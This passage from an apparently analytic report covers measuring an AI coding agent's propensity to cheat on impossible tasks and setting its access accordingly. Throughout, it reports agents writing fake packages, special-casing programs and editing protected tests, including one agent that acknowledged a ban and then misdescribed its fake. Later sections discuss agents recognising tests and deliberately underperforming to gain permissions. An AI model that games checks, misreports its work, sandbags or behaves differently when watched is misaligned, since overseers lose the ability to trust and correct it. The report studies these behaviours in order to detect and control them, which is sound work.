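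| Measures against cheating | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Strict instruction to stop, reporting tool, and a run that ends after a report | 0 | 0 |

The first row probably overstates the models' tendency to misbehave. Nobody had told the agents not to write a replacement package, and programmers sometimes write one for good reasons. But in an earlier experiment with SetupX, a published set-up agent, Qwen faked the package in 15 of 24 runs despite an explicit ban in the prompt. In one of these runs, the agent acknowledged the ban and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup".

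The software around the model affected cheating as much as the instructions did. When Matter added its most effective set of measures to Repo2Run, another published agent, Qwen still cheated in all 16 runs. Changing how the model called its tools lowered the number only to 13. The cheating stopped when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to pass the tests. The tasks were impossible throughout, so changes to the software and prompt lowered the same model's propensity to cheat from 1 to 0. A company that tests an agent on impossible tasks should therefore use the software and instructions the agent will have at work.

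*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports almost no cheating by three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models repaired software in which one test contradicted the specification, and were told not to edit the tests. None edited the protected test in 46 ordinary runs. When a forged message claimed that someone had authorised the edit, they made it in 3 of 52 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of these three edits, both when it had a full set of command-line tools.

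These results offer limited reassurance. Zhang counted only edits to the protected test, so the figures would omit any agent that wrote a special case into the program itself, and every cheat that Ghosh observed was of this kind. The groups were also small, with two to seven runs for each model in each condition. Seven clean runs favour "mostly honest" over "quick to cheat" by about 20 to 1, but two favour it by only 2.4 to 1.

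### Blocking ordinary tasks, and recording when the agent is stuck

The company can learn more by taking ordinary tasks and making a random half of them impossible, for instance by removing a file the agent needs. Because the tasks are chosen at random, the two halves should differ only in the added obstacle. Suppose the agent cheats in 4% of runs on the unchanged tasks. If it cheats in 40% of runs on the impossible tasks, its propensity to cheat when blocked is 0.40, and it was blocked in a tenth of the runs on unchanged tasks. If it cheats in 8% of runs on the impossible tasks, its propensity is 0.08, and it was blocked in half of the runs on unchanged tasks.

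The tester has to make sure that the blocked tasks are impossible. Matter altered four real software projects and gave them to SetupX. In three of them, the missing part was available from a public source, and the agent restored it honestly. The fourth needed a secret key that did not exist anywhere in the project, so the agent invented a key and changed the test to match. A tester who assumed all four were impossible and counted every pass as cheating would have been wrong about three.

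The most direct design is to record whether the agent had an honest route in each run, then divide the number of cheats by the number of runs without one. Test logs rarely show whether an honest route existed, but the tester can estimate how often it did not, for example by giving the agent the same tasks again and scoring the results on hidden inputs that only a real solution handles. The share it fails is an estimate of d. By the same calculation as before, 9 to 13 such runs would on average separate a difficulty of 10% from one of 50% at odds of 100 to 1. This method requires the vendor to share its tasks, and it assumes that the agent honestly tries to solve them, which a model that underperforms on purpose would not do.

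Any of these designs should also count failed attempts to cheat, since a count of successes alone would understate the propensity.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case in which the tester already knows what a working test should find. Matter's positive control was a software project that the agents could set up by following its documentation. They succeeded in every graded run, and none reported a problem. Broken test equipment therefore cannot explain the results on the impossible projects, and the instruction to stop did not make the agents give up on work they could do.

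A clean result needs a different control, an agent told to cheat. If the test catches only half of that agent's cheats, the tester should roughly double the rates measured for other agents. In Ghosh's study, where fixed rules caught about half of the cheats, a propensity of 0.40 would have appeared as about 0.20.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used a similar check when they measured milder tendencies such as risk aversion. They instructed twelve models to lean in one direction or the other, in seven steps from −3 to +3, and compared the measured tendency with the instructed level. In most cases the correlation was at least 0.9, but for one model's introversion it was only 0.12. Either the questions failed to detect a real change or the model did not follow the instructions, and this check cannot show which.

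### Why rates from different tests are often not comparable

Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each estimate is accurate. This applies if the company wants to compare its agent's 4% with the rate another vendor reports. It also applies when researchers rank AI systems and attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a system do something prohibited. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these rankings are unfounded.

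Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a language model and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 responses to each harmful request and succeeded if the most promising one complied, while the older attack collected only one response. If each response had a 1% chance of complying, at least one of 392 would comply 98% of the time. In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests to a model 50 times each without any special attack, and at least one response complied for 83% of the requests.

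If every task carries the same risk, an agent that misbehaves in 4% of single runs will misbehave at least once in five runs on about 18% of tasks. Two vendors could therefore correctly report 4% and 18% for the same agent, if one counts single runs and the other counts tasks with any misbehavior in five runs.

A test can also include requests that are fine to answer. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities from that set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A system that answers the other nine may score as unsafe without having done anything wrong.

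Errors in judging the results can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems both comply with half of all harmful requests, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge flags 90% of the first system's violations and 30% of its safe responses, that system's measured violation rate is 60%. If the judge flags 76% of the second system's violations and 16% of its safe responses, the measured rate is 46%. A tester therefore has to check the judge's errors separately for each system.

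Kaur points out that an attack that works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe systems alike can't help a tester tell which kind they have. The company should compare its agent with another only if both attempted the same tasks the same number of times and cheating was detected equally reliably in both.

### Item response theory

Item response theory tries to separate the test-taker from the questions statistically. Its standard formula gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly:

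P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a = 1, a person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so it has the same ambiguity as a crossed design. Examiners usually remove the ambiguity by setting the group's average ability to zero, but then a score depends on who else took the test. Some AI researchers instead fix the difficulty scale with a rubric that defines each level, and ask a language model to rate every question against it.

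In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the formula to propensities. More ability never makes a correct answer less likely, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless. Each question therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a model does well if its propensity θ lies between them:

P(correct) = A × L(a(θ − l)) × L(a(u − θ)), where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also increase a for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 50% at both edges. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

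One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it is worth the most on average. They place the band for this question between −3 and 1 on a scale where positive values mean caution. With a = 1 before the adjustment, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so 54% of the time, and a very cautious model at 2 does so 17% of the time.

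The researchers studied four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. For each, they used AI tools to generate about 250 multiple-choice questions, which four of the researchers checked. GPT-4.1 rated the limits for each question. The twelve models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1, and none acted as an agent.

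Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. This works for a bias, which can appear in any choice, but not for a propensity to cheat when stuck, because an easy task never leaves the agent stuck. Impossible tasks also remove the effect of ability, because no amount of ability is enough to solve them.

Predictions improved only modestly. On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, the average accuracy score rose from about 0.68 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guesswork, when the predictor also used the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. The gain was 0.019 on unseen benchmarks. It shrank to 0.0015, which could easily be chance, when the predictor had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks.

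### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the method to 28 propensities. These include temporal discounting (a preference for rewards now over rewards later), the need for power, narcissism and conformity. Experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with an intended band. The researchers have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system.

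Romero and colleagues checked whether another model, GPT-5.1, would rate the questions the same way without seeing the intended bands. It chose the same band for 30.5% of them, and both limits of its band were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 6.2% of the questions about psychopathy to 62.1% of those about cooperativeness. Since the scale has only seven levels, a difference of one level is substantial. Agreement between two language models also doesn't make a rating correct, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth.

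Wrong ratings would bias the estimated propensity. If a rater sets both limits one level too high on every question, each model's estimated propensity will also be one level too high. Similarly, in the product model, a tester who believes the vendor's tasks blocked the agent half the time will calculate a propensity of 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08, but if the tasks really blocked it a quarter of the time, the propensity is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. Random rating errors do less harm because some of them cancel.

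The battery is of little use to the company so far. It doesn't directly measure readiness to cheat when stuck. Conformity may be the closest of its 28 propensities, but it has only 48 questions, the fewest of any. The questions also describe situations instead of letting an agent act in them, and a model's answers poorly predict what an agent does.

### One propensity or several?

All these designs assume that an agent has the same propensity across the tasks in the test. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They fitted item response models to the results of 81 models on 398 requests. If refusal were a single trait, one number per model should predict which requests that model refuses.

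Formulas that gave each model several numbers predicted unseen results better than formulas that gave it one. The standard formula, which uses one number per model, had an error of 0.470. A more flexible one-number version reduced the error to 0.322, and versions with two or more numbers reduced it to about 0.28. The error fell to 0.258 when each model had separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

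They also found a few requests on which models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently even though their overall refusal scores matched. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on the narrower scores. This suggests, but does not prove, that the overall score had mixed different kinds of behaviour.

An agent that often tampers with tests may be no more likely than others to use a forbidden password. If so, a propensity measured on one kind of misbehaviour would be too high or too low for the other. The company should include an impossible task for each kind it worries about, especially use of the database password that comes with broad access.

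### Are impossible tasks representative?

An agent may be more inclined to cheat on an impossible task than when it gets stuck on ordinary work, because it fails for longer. Suppose the mostly honest agent has a propensity of 0.08 on ordinary tasks and 0.16 on impossible ones. The company would measure 0.16 and conclude that the vendor's tasks blocked the agent 25% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. It would then forecast a misbehaviour rate of 9.6% on work that blocks the agent 60% of the time, but the true rate is 4.8% if the propensity stays at 0.08. With the payoffs assumed earlier, this error would make the company choose narrow access when broad access is worth more.

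The estimate can also be too low. Many impossible tasks contain two tests that contradict each other, which an agent can point out without admitting failure. An agent that always reports contradictions, but cheats in 40% of the runs where a problem is too hard, would have a measured propensity of zero. Agents cheated on almost none of Gomez's hard problems with correct checkers, which suggests the estimate is not too low, but perhaps they didn't cheat because they could solve them.

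The company could test whether the cheating rate depends on the obstacle by removing a file from some tasks, giving others contradictory requirements and making others far too hard for any current agent. If the rates are similar, the company can reasonably base a forecast on a single figure for the propensity to cheat. If they differ, it needs to know which obstacles its own work will contain.

### Agents that recognise a test

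An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. If it recognises a share t of the tests and never cheats in those, its cheating rate on impossible tasks is q × (1 − t). An agent that is quick to cheat (q = 0.40) but recognises 80% of the tests would cheat in 8% of runs, the same rate as the mostly honest agent. More runs would not help separate them, because the rate is again a product of two unknowns. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that someone is testing it, adding more kinds of test yields little, because every result reflects that strategy.

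Suppose the agent recognises the vendor's ordinary tests as often as it recognises the impossible tasks. The company would then compare a misbehaviour rate of 4% on the ordinary tests with 8% on the impossible tasks and correctly conclude that the ordinary tests blocked the agent half the time. But for work that blocks the agent 60% of the time, it would forecast a rate of 4.8%, while an agent that no longer believed it was being tested would misbehave in 24% of runs.

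An agent that recognizes a test can also become more likely to cheat, if it concludes that nothing in the test has real consequences. In one of Matter's runs, the agent reasoned that it had to create a fake package because it was in a test environment, though it may have meant only a place for running software tests. After another agent remarked that a project looked like a test set-up, Matter made the projects more realistic. But in Zhang's study, when Gemini saw a report that another agent had edited the test and gone unpunished, it often treated the report as a trap and did not edit the test itself.

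Researchers can look for such remarks in an agent's written reasoning, but an agent can recognise a test without saying so. It is safer to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. While the agent has narrow access, the company could put a few impossible repairs into the ordinary queue, where the agent uses its usual tools and an engineer already reviews every change. If one task in every 20 were an impossible repair, the company would collect 40 such runs over 800 tasks.

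## What does a restriction do to later learning?

Restricting the agent to small repairs prevents misbehaviour, but it also prevents the company from finding out whether the agent would have misbehaved without the restriction. An agent that misbehaves only when stuck will behave well on repairs that never block it, however strong its tendency to misbehave. Unless the company plants impossible repairs in the queue, it may be as uncertain after a year of narrow access as it was on the first day.

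### A clean record under narrow access

Suppose the small repairs never block the agent. Both explanations then predict a clean record, so clean repairs don't change the odds between them. A company that starts at even odds still has even odds after 1,000 repairs. Narrow access is the better choice at even odds, so the company keeps it and collects another 1,000 repairs of the same kind. If the agent is mostly honest, the company gives up 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.32 units per task for as long as it uses the agent, or 320 units over 1,000 tasks.

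This record would look the same whether the restrictions are stopping an agent that is quick to cheat or the agent is mostly honest and doesn't need them, so it can't show which is true. Engineers may still take it as proof that the restrictions work or that they are unnecessary, depending on what they already thought of the agent.

If small repairs sometimes block the agent, the company still learns about it, but slowly. If 5% of repairs block it, an agent that is quick to cheat misbehaves in 2% of repairs and a mostly honest one in 0.4%. By the same calculation as for impossible tasks, the company then needs about 180 repairs on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 if the agent is quick to cheat, and 310 if it is mostly honest. If only 1% of repairs block the agent, those numbers rise to about 920 and 1,560. Collecting this evidence takes no extra work, since an engineer reviews every change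 anyway. However, the company has to know how often repairs block the agent, because otherwise a low rate of misbehavior could again mean either an honest agent or easy work.

### Why a sensible decision-maker can stop learning

Economists have studied this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who does not know the demand for a product to a gambler choosing between two slot machines, since both learn about an option only by trying it. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

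*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proved a more general version for decision-makers who value present rewards above future ones. These decision-makers' beliefs eventually converge, but not always to the truth. In some cases it is optimal to keep experimenting until the truth is clear, and in others to stop earlier, because an experiment reduces present reward and may never increase later rewards enough to make up for it.

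*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies the problem closest to the company's. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which one. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which curve is correct. The seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue given current beliefs. When the seller's probability for the second curve reaches two thirds, that price is 1, and the seller's beliefs stop changing. The seller then keeps charging 1, although the best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second.

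The seller can get stuck at that belief even after starting from a different one. According to Harrison and colleagues' formula, a seller who starts at even odds always gets stuck if the second curve is correct, and gets stuck half the time if the first one is. The loss is only 6% to 8% of the revenue from each sale, but it continues indefinitely.

The company is in a worse position than the seller, who gets stuck at only one belief. Narrow access is the company's best choice whenever the probability that the agent is mostly honest is below five sixths, so unless the company starts out very confident in the agent, it is stuck from the first task.

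In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is one in which each player does what is best given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens (Fudenberg and Levine, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993). The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but because nobody does, no player ever sees anything that contradicts them. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) considers policy makers with false beliefs of this kind.

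A company that wrongly believes its agent would cheat under broad access fits this description, because all its forecasts about small repairs come true. If the company instead thinks cheating is as likely as not, it is uncertain rather than wrong, but it makes the same choice and sees the same record. It can still learn something without granting broad access. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine narrow the range of untested beliefs by letting players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs. The nearest equivalent for the company would be to ask the vendor what the agent's training rewarded, especially whether it rewarded passing a test by any means.

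### Blaming the task

By contrast, a company that trusts its agent too much collects plenty of evidence under broad access. But the company may blame the tasks for poor results, as it might when an agent withholds effort, and give the agent more tools and credentials.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses this kind of error. In its model, a person repeatedly chooses an action and sees a result, which depends on the action, the person's ability, an unknown outside factor and chance. The person is certain that his ability is higher than it is. When the results disappoint him, he concludes that the outside factor is worse than he thought and adjusts his action. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, his belief about the outside factor settles on a single wrong value. At that value, the average result he expects from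 his action matches the average he gets, so he has no reason to reconsider.

One of their examples fits the company if we relabel the terms. The result is the agent's soundness, minus the difficulty of the work, minus a penalty of half a unit for each unit of access the company grants above or below what the difficulty warrants. True soundness and true difficulty are both 0, but the company is certain that soundness is 1.

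With access at the correct level, 0, the company expects a result of 1 and gets 0. It attributes the gap to a difficulty of 0.67, because 1 − 0.67 − 0.33 = 0. If it cannot change the agent's access, its estimate stays at 0.67 and does no damage. If it can, it raises access to 0.67 and the result falls to −0.33, which it takes as evidence that the task is even harder. Its estimate of the difficulty rises to 1.11, then to 1.41, and settles at 2, where the company expects 1 − 2 = −1 and gets −1, although the excess access causes the whole loss.

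The company therefore ends up with a worse belief and worse results when it is free to act on what it has learned. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.8 per unit makes the error larger, with the estimate settling at 5 and the result at −4. Comparing forecasts with results would not reveal the mistake, because by then the company hardly varies the agent's access and its forecasts are right on average. Heidhues and colleagues note that repeatedly trying two different actions would expose the mistake. With the penalty at 0.5, the company expects that cutting access back to 0 would lower the result from −1 to −2, but it would actually raise the result to 0.

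There is some evidence that people make this error. In the lab study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, participants with a biased view of themselves formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and letting them experiment sometimes made things worse. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that when learning with a mistaken model has several possible end points of a certain stable kind, each is very likely to be reached from some initial beliefs. Two companies with the same agent could therefore settle on different restrictions if they started with different beliefs.

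The same mechanism can also lead to too much restriction. In one case that Heidhues and colleagues discuss, a manager blames a subordinate for disappointing work and tightens control, which undermines the subordinate's motivation and makes the work worse. A company that is too sure of its own instructions and software might likewise blame the agent and withdraw tools. In the earlier example, withdrawing internet access raised the misbehaviour rate from 24% to 27% because it removed honest ways to do the task. This company would see the increase as a reason to withdraw something else.

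The analogy with an AI agent holds when the company treats its trust in the agent as settled and learns only about the tasks. The company need not be completely certain about the agent at the start. In an extension of the model, people who are initially unsure of their ability but overestimate their own contribution end up with the same wrong belief about the outside factor. A monitor that misses half of an agent's cheats could bias the company in a similar way.

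However, the analogy breaks down if results depend only on the product q × d. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a person's long-run choice is always right if ability and the outside factor affect results only through one combined quantity, and essentially only then. Suppose the company is certain that q = 0.30 when it is really 0.40. It sees a misbehaviour rate of 24% under broad access and concludes that the tasks block the agent 80% of the time, not 60%. Both figures are wrong but their product is right, so the company correctly withdraws broad access. The error does harm when the company's response targets one of the causes separately, for instance if it grants a password that would help an honest agent with hard tasks but gives this agent more ways to misbehave.

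A company also cannot blame every result on difficulty. If the company is certain that q = 0.08, even impossible tasks would produce a misbehavior rate of only 8%, so a rate of 24% over many tasks would contradict that belief. Heidhues and colleagues, by contrast, assume that some value of the outside factor can always explain the results.

They also find that too little confidence does limited damage. If the company in the example thought that soundness was −1, access would settle 0.67 below the right level and the loss would be 0.33, compared with 1 for the same amount of overconfidence. This should not reassure a company that distrusts its agent, because the result requires outcomes to remain informative at every level of access, and they don't if the small repairs never block the agent.

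### What a live trial costs

The company can learn more most directly by granting broad access for a while. At even odds, broad access has an expected value of −0.44 per task and narrow access 0.2, so the trial lowers expected value by 0.64 per task.

Each misbehaviour multiplies the odds that the agent is quick to cheat by 5, the same factor as on impossible tasks, but each task without misbehaviour multiplies the odds that it is mostly honest by only 0.952 / 0.76 = 1.25. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct description therefore takes about 14 tasks on average if the agent is quick to cheat and 22 if it is mostly honest.

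A trial of 22 tasks therefore loses the company an expected 22 × 0.64 = 14.1 units. If it settled whether the agent is mostly honest, the company would gain an average of 0.16 units on each later task and make up the loss after 88 of them. But 22 tasks often don't settle this. The company should switch to broad access only if the odds that the agent is mostly honest exceed 5 to 1, which here requires at most one misbehaviour in the trial. A mostly honest agent has a 71% chance of meeting that requirement. Allowing for wrong decisions about access, the company makes up the loss after 142 later tasks.

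The table compares this trial with some alternatives. Each starts from even odds, and the company grants broad access afterwards only if the odds justify it.

| Trial | Expected cost | Chance of broad access afterwards if mostly honest | The same chance if quick to cheat | Later tasks needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks | 14.1 | 71% | 2% | 142 |
| 40 tasks | 25.6 | 96% | 2% | 189 |
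| Until the odds reach 20 to 1 either way | about 9 | 97% | 4% | about 75 |
| Until the first misbehaviour, or 14 clean tasks | 1.6 | 50% | 2% | 25 |

Trials that can end early cost much less, because the company stops quickly if the agent is bad. If the trial ends at the first misbehaviour, an agent that is quick to cheat lasts only four tasks on average. But this rule also rejects half of the mostly honest agents. If the company expects to use the agent for more than about 130 tasks afterwards, it does better to continue the trial until the odds reach 20 to 1. If it has only a couple of dozen tasks left, none of these trials is worth running, and the company should keep the agent's access narrow.

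Harrison and colleagues found that a little deliberate experimentation solves most of their seller's problem. A seller who never experimented lost the equivalent of about 27 ideal sales over the first 500 customers, and the loss kept growing. With the best settings, a seller who charged a test price whenever learning was about to stop lost about 4 ideal sales over 2,000 customers. They also proved that the total loss with this approach stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

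A greater concern than the average loss is that the agent may be quick to cheat, in which case it would misbehave about five times over 22 tasks. The average loss of 0.64 per task includes those incidents at 10 units each, but a company that could not survive even one of them should not run the trial. If the company already thinks "mostly honest" is three times as likely as "quick to cheat", the average loss is only 0.16 per task.

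### Cheaper evidence

The company has several ways to learn without giving the agent unrestricted access to its systems. There appears to be no published comparison of them for AI agents, so the figures here are worked examples. The impossible repairs described earlier are among the most efficient. Because they block the agent every time, about 8 to 11 of them would on average produce odds of 20 to 1, which is fewer than a live trial needs. But they provide no evidence about how the agent behaves with tools it doesn't yet have.

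A realistic simulation can include copies of those tools. For example, the company could build a replica of its internal database, fill it with invented customers and give the agent a password that works only there. Each test might require only some computing time and a review of the log, so the company could run hundreds. But the replica may lack whatever would tempt the agent in the real system.

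Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent that is quick to cheat would behave in the simulation just like a mostly honest one. A long, good record in the simulation can then multiply the odds that the agent is mostly honest by at most 1 / 0.20 = 5. If the company starts from even odds, the odds would never get past 5 to 1, the point at which broad access becomes the better choice. Hundreds of runs would bring the odds close to that limit, and thousands more would add almost nothing.

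In a shadow run, the agent receives a copy of a real task, and software records the actions it tries to take without carrying them out. The tasks are as difficult as the company's own work because they are copied from it. Shadow runs are a good way to test whether the agent would try to use a forbidden password. They work less well for long tasks, because the software has to invent a reply after each blocked action. If each reply has a 95% chance of being realistic, only about 36% of runs with 20 such replies stay realistic throughout. A bad reply may also cause the agent to get stuck, which would make the task look harder than it is.

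Finally, the company could give the agent broad access on a small, randomly chosen share of the large tasks, with an engineer watching. Suppose the engineer's time costs 0.5 units per task and her supervision reduces the damage from each misbehaviour from 10 units to 3. Broad access is then worth −0.22 if the agent is quick to cheat and 0.36 if it is mostly honest. The average is 0.07, which is 0.13 less than the value of narrow access. This loss is about a fifth of the loss from an unsupervised trial. If the company chose 5% of tasks, it would collect 22 results over 440 tasks and lose about 3 units in total. The engineer should also record the attempts to misbehave that she stops.

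Some theoretical work supports small, steady experiments. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that a decision-maker can always learn any identified quantity with a policy whose payoff is arbitrarily close to the best possible. They also show that other policies with nearly the same payoff can lead to very different beliefs in the long run. So the company may be able to avoid permanent ignorance while giving up little payoff, but choosing a policy with a nearly optimal payoff doesn't guarantee this.

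### Tasks that the agent never gets

Even a company that grants some broad access sees how the agent behaves only on the tasks it allows. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Judges likewise learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release him.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly a decision-maker can go wrong by learning only from accepted cases. Every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only a tenth of them, who share some characteristic. Since all the accepted applicants repay, retraining gives that characteristic the greatest weight the model allows, which lowers the other applicants' scores as far as possible. With data on all applicants, the same procedure would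 give the characteristic no weight.

Suppose a company lets engineers choose which large tasks the agent gets, they choose 30%, and the agent misbehaves on 4% of these. The rate over all large tasks could be as low as 1.2%, if the agent would never misbehave on the rest, or as high as 71.2%, if it always would. The company could narrow this range with an extra assumption, but not with more tasks chosen in the same way. If it is confident that the remaining tasks would block the agent at most 80% of the time, and that the agent's propensity to misbehave when blocked is at most 0.40, then the agent would misbehave on at most 32% of those tasks, and the overall rate could not exceed 23.6%.

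Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study such bounds to judge how accurate and fair an algorithm is. Without assumptions about how cases were selected, they can often determine only a range. They can determine the exact answer if selection depends only on recorded features of a case and every kind of case has some chance of selection. Choosing tasks at random meets both conditions, even if some tasks are more likely to be chosen than others. If the company selects half of the easier tasks and a tenth of the harder ones at random, it can correct for the difference by counting each harder task five times as heavily as each easier one. Engineers who pick tasks by instinct will probably violate the conditions, because they avoid work that looks risky for reasons nobody records.

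If the company can't select at random, it can plan for the worst outcome within the bounds. Valdrighi and colleagues retrain on real outcomes for accepted applicants and pessimistic estimates for the rest. They prove that each retrained model stays within a limited distance of the one complete data would give, and that this distance shrinks as the bounds tighten. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining on every applicant's outcome.

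The problem will become more common if software decides which actions an agent may take. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small model that predicts which actions are worth the computing power they use, lets a larger system carry out only those, and learns from the results. The method is meant to save computing power rather than prevent misbehaviour, but a safety filter built the same way would also never learn whether the actions it blocked were harmless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not replace exploration when the predictions are uncertain.

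### When the agent changes

The analysis so far assumes that the agent stays the same while the company learns about it, but vendors often replace their models, and a new version may have a different propensity. Suppose the company has reached odds of 20 to 1 that its agent is mostly honest when the vendor updates the model. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the update returns those odds to even, the probability that the agent is mostly honest falls from 95% to 82%. That is just below the five-sixths threshold, so the company should return to narrow access or test the agent again. A new trial would lose only about 0.03 per task, because the company still has good reason to expect an honest agent.

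Frequent updates also leave less time for a trial's benefits to outweigh its losses. If the vendor replaces the model after every 60 tasks and no evidence carries over, the trial that ends at the first misbehaviour is still worth running, but one that continues until the odds reach 20 to 1 is not.

Some evidence from before an update may still apply afterwards if the company can limit how much the update changes the agent. Valdrighi and colleagues use past outcomes in this way to narrow the range for cases that a lender no longer accepts. If the agent misbehaved on 5% of a certain kind of task, and no update can change this rate by more than 3 percentage points, the rate after two updates is at most 11%. Nobody has established such a limit for AI agents, and small changes can have large effects. Matter turned a model that cheated in every run into one that never did by changing only the software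 and instructions around it. The company could likewise invalidate its own evidence by rewriting a prompt. A single trial before deployment would miss such a change, but supervising a small random share of tasks for as long as the agent is in use could detect it.

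## What changes if the agent responds to how its results will be used?

So far, we have assumed that when the agent gets stuck, it cheats with probability q, whatever the company does with the result. But the agent might instead behave as if it took the consequences into account. If poor results bring more access, it may do badly on purpose, and the company's estimates of the task's difficulty and the agent's propensity to cheat would then both be wrong.

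Economists distinguish adverse selection (hidden type), where one party doesn't know what kind of partner it has, from moral hazard (hidden action), where one party can't see what the other does. An insurer faces both, since people who know they are bad risks buy more cover and people with cover may take less care. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats the two as special cases of one model. The problem is adverse selection if only the agent's aims are hidden and the principal can dictate its actions, and moral hazard if the principal knows what the agent can do but not what it did.

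The company doesn't know whether its agent is quick to cheat. When the agent reports that a task was impossible, the company also doesn't know whether the agent tried.

### When the agent can make a task look hard

The company could estimate how hard the vendor's tasks were by having the agent attempt them again and counting the failures, but this works only if the agent tries its best. Suppose the agent is quick to cheat and the tasks really blocked it 10% of the time. If it withholds effort on 44% of the tasks it could solve, it fails about half of all the tasks. The company then overestimates how often the tasks blocked the agent and wrongly concludes that the agent is mostly honest.

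An agent that deliberately underperforms also looks like a poor programmer. A company that reserves broad access for strong programmers would give this agent less, so whether underperforming helps the agent depends on the company's rule.

Impossible tasks prevent this distortion because no agent can make them harder. But an agent that expects to lose access for cheating may behave well on impossible tasks and cheat later.

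### A rule that links results to permissions

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a principal who knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do. The principal first commits to a rule that assigns permissions to every possible test result. The agent, which knows both its wants and its abilities, then chooses which result to produce, receives the permissions assigned to that result, and acts.

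The central assumption is that an agent can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability. Test results therefore give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

A good rule has to ensure that the agent both reveals its type and behaves as intended afterwards. A rule can fail at both. For example, an agent might pretend it can't write database queries, receive a password that the company therefore considers harmless in its hands, and then use it. In the model, the company loses nothing by never permitting more than the agent has shown it can do, because an agent that performed honestly couldn't have used the extra permission anyway. The limit also reduces what an agent can gain by hiding its ability.

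In their example of underperformance, the agent picks a number and tends to pick one that is too high. One interpretation they suggest is that the number is an amount of money and the permission is a spending limit. Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to exceed it by a fixed sum, its bias. The principal doesn't know the right amount, and her loss is the square of the error.

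The best limit is $90 for an agent with a $10 bias and $60 for an agent with a $40 bias. Each limit equals the average right amount on the tasks where the agent reaches it. For example, the agent with a $40 bias reaches its $60 limit whenever the right amount is above $20, and the right amount on those tasks averages $60.

Now suppose there are two equally likely agents. The less capable one can manage purchases of up to $80 and the more capable one up to $100. Both prefer a higher limit.

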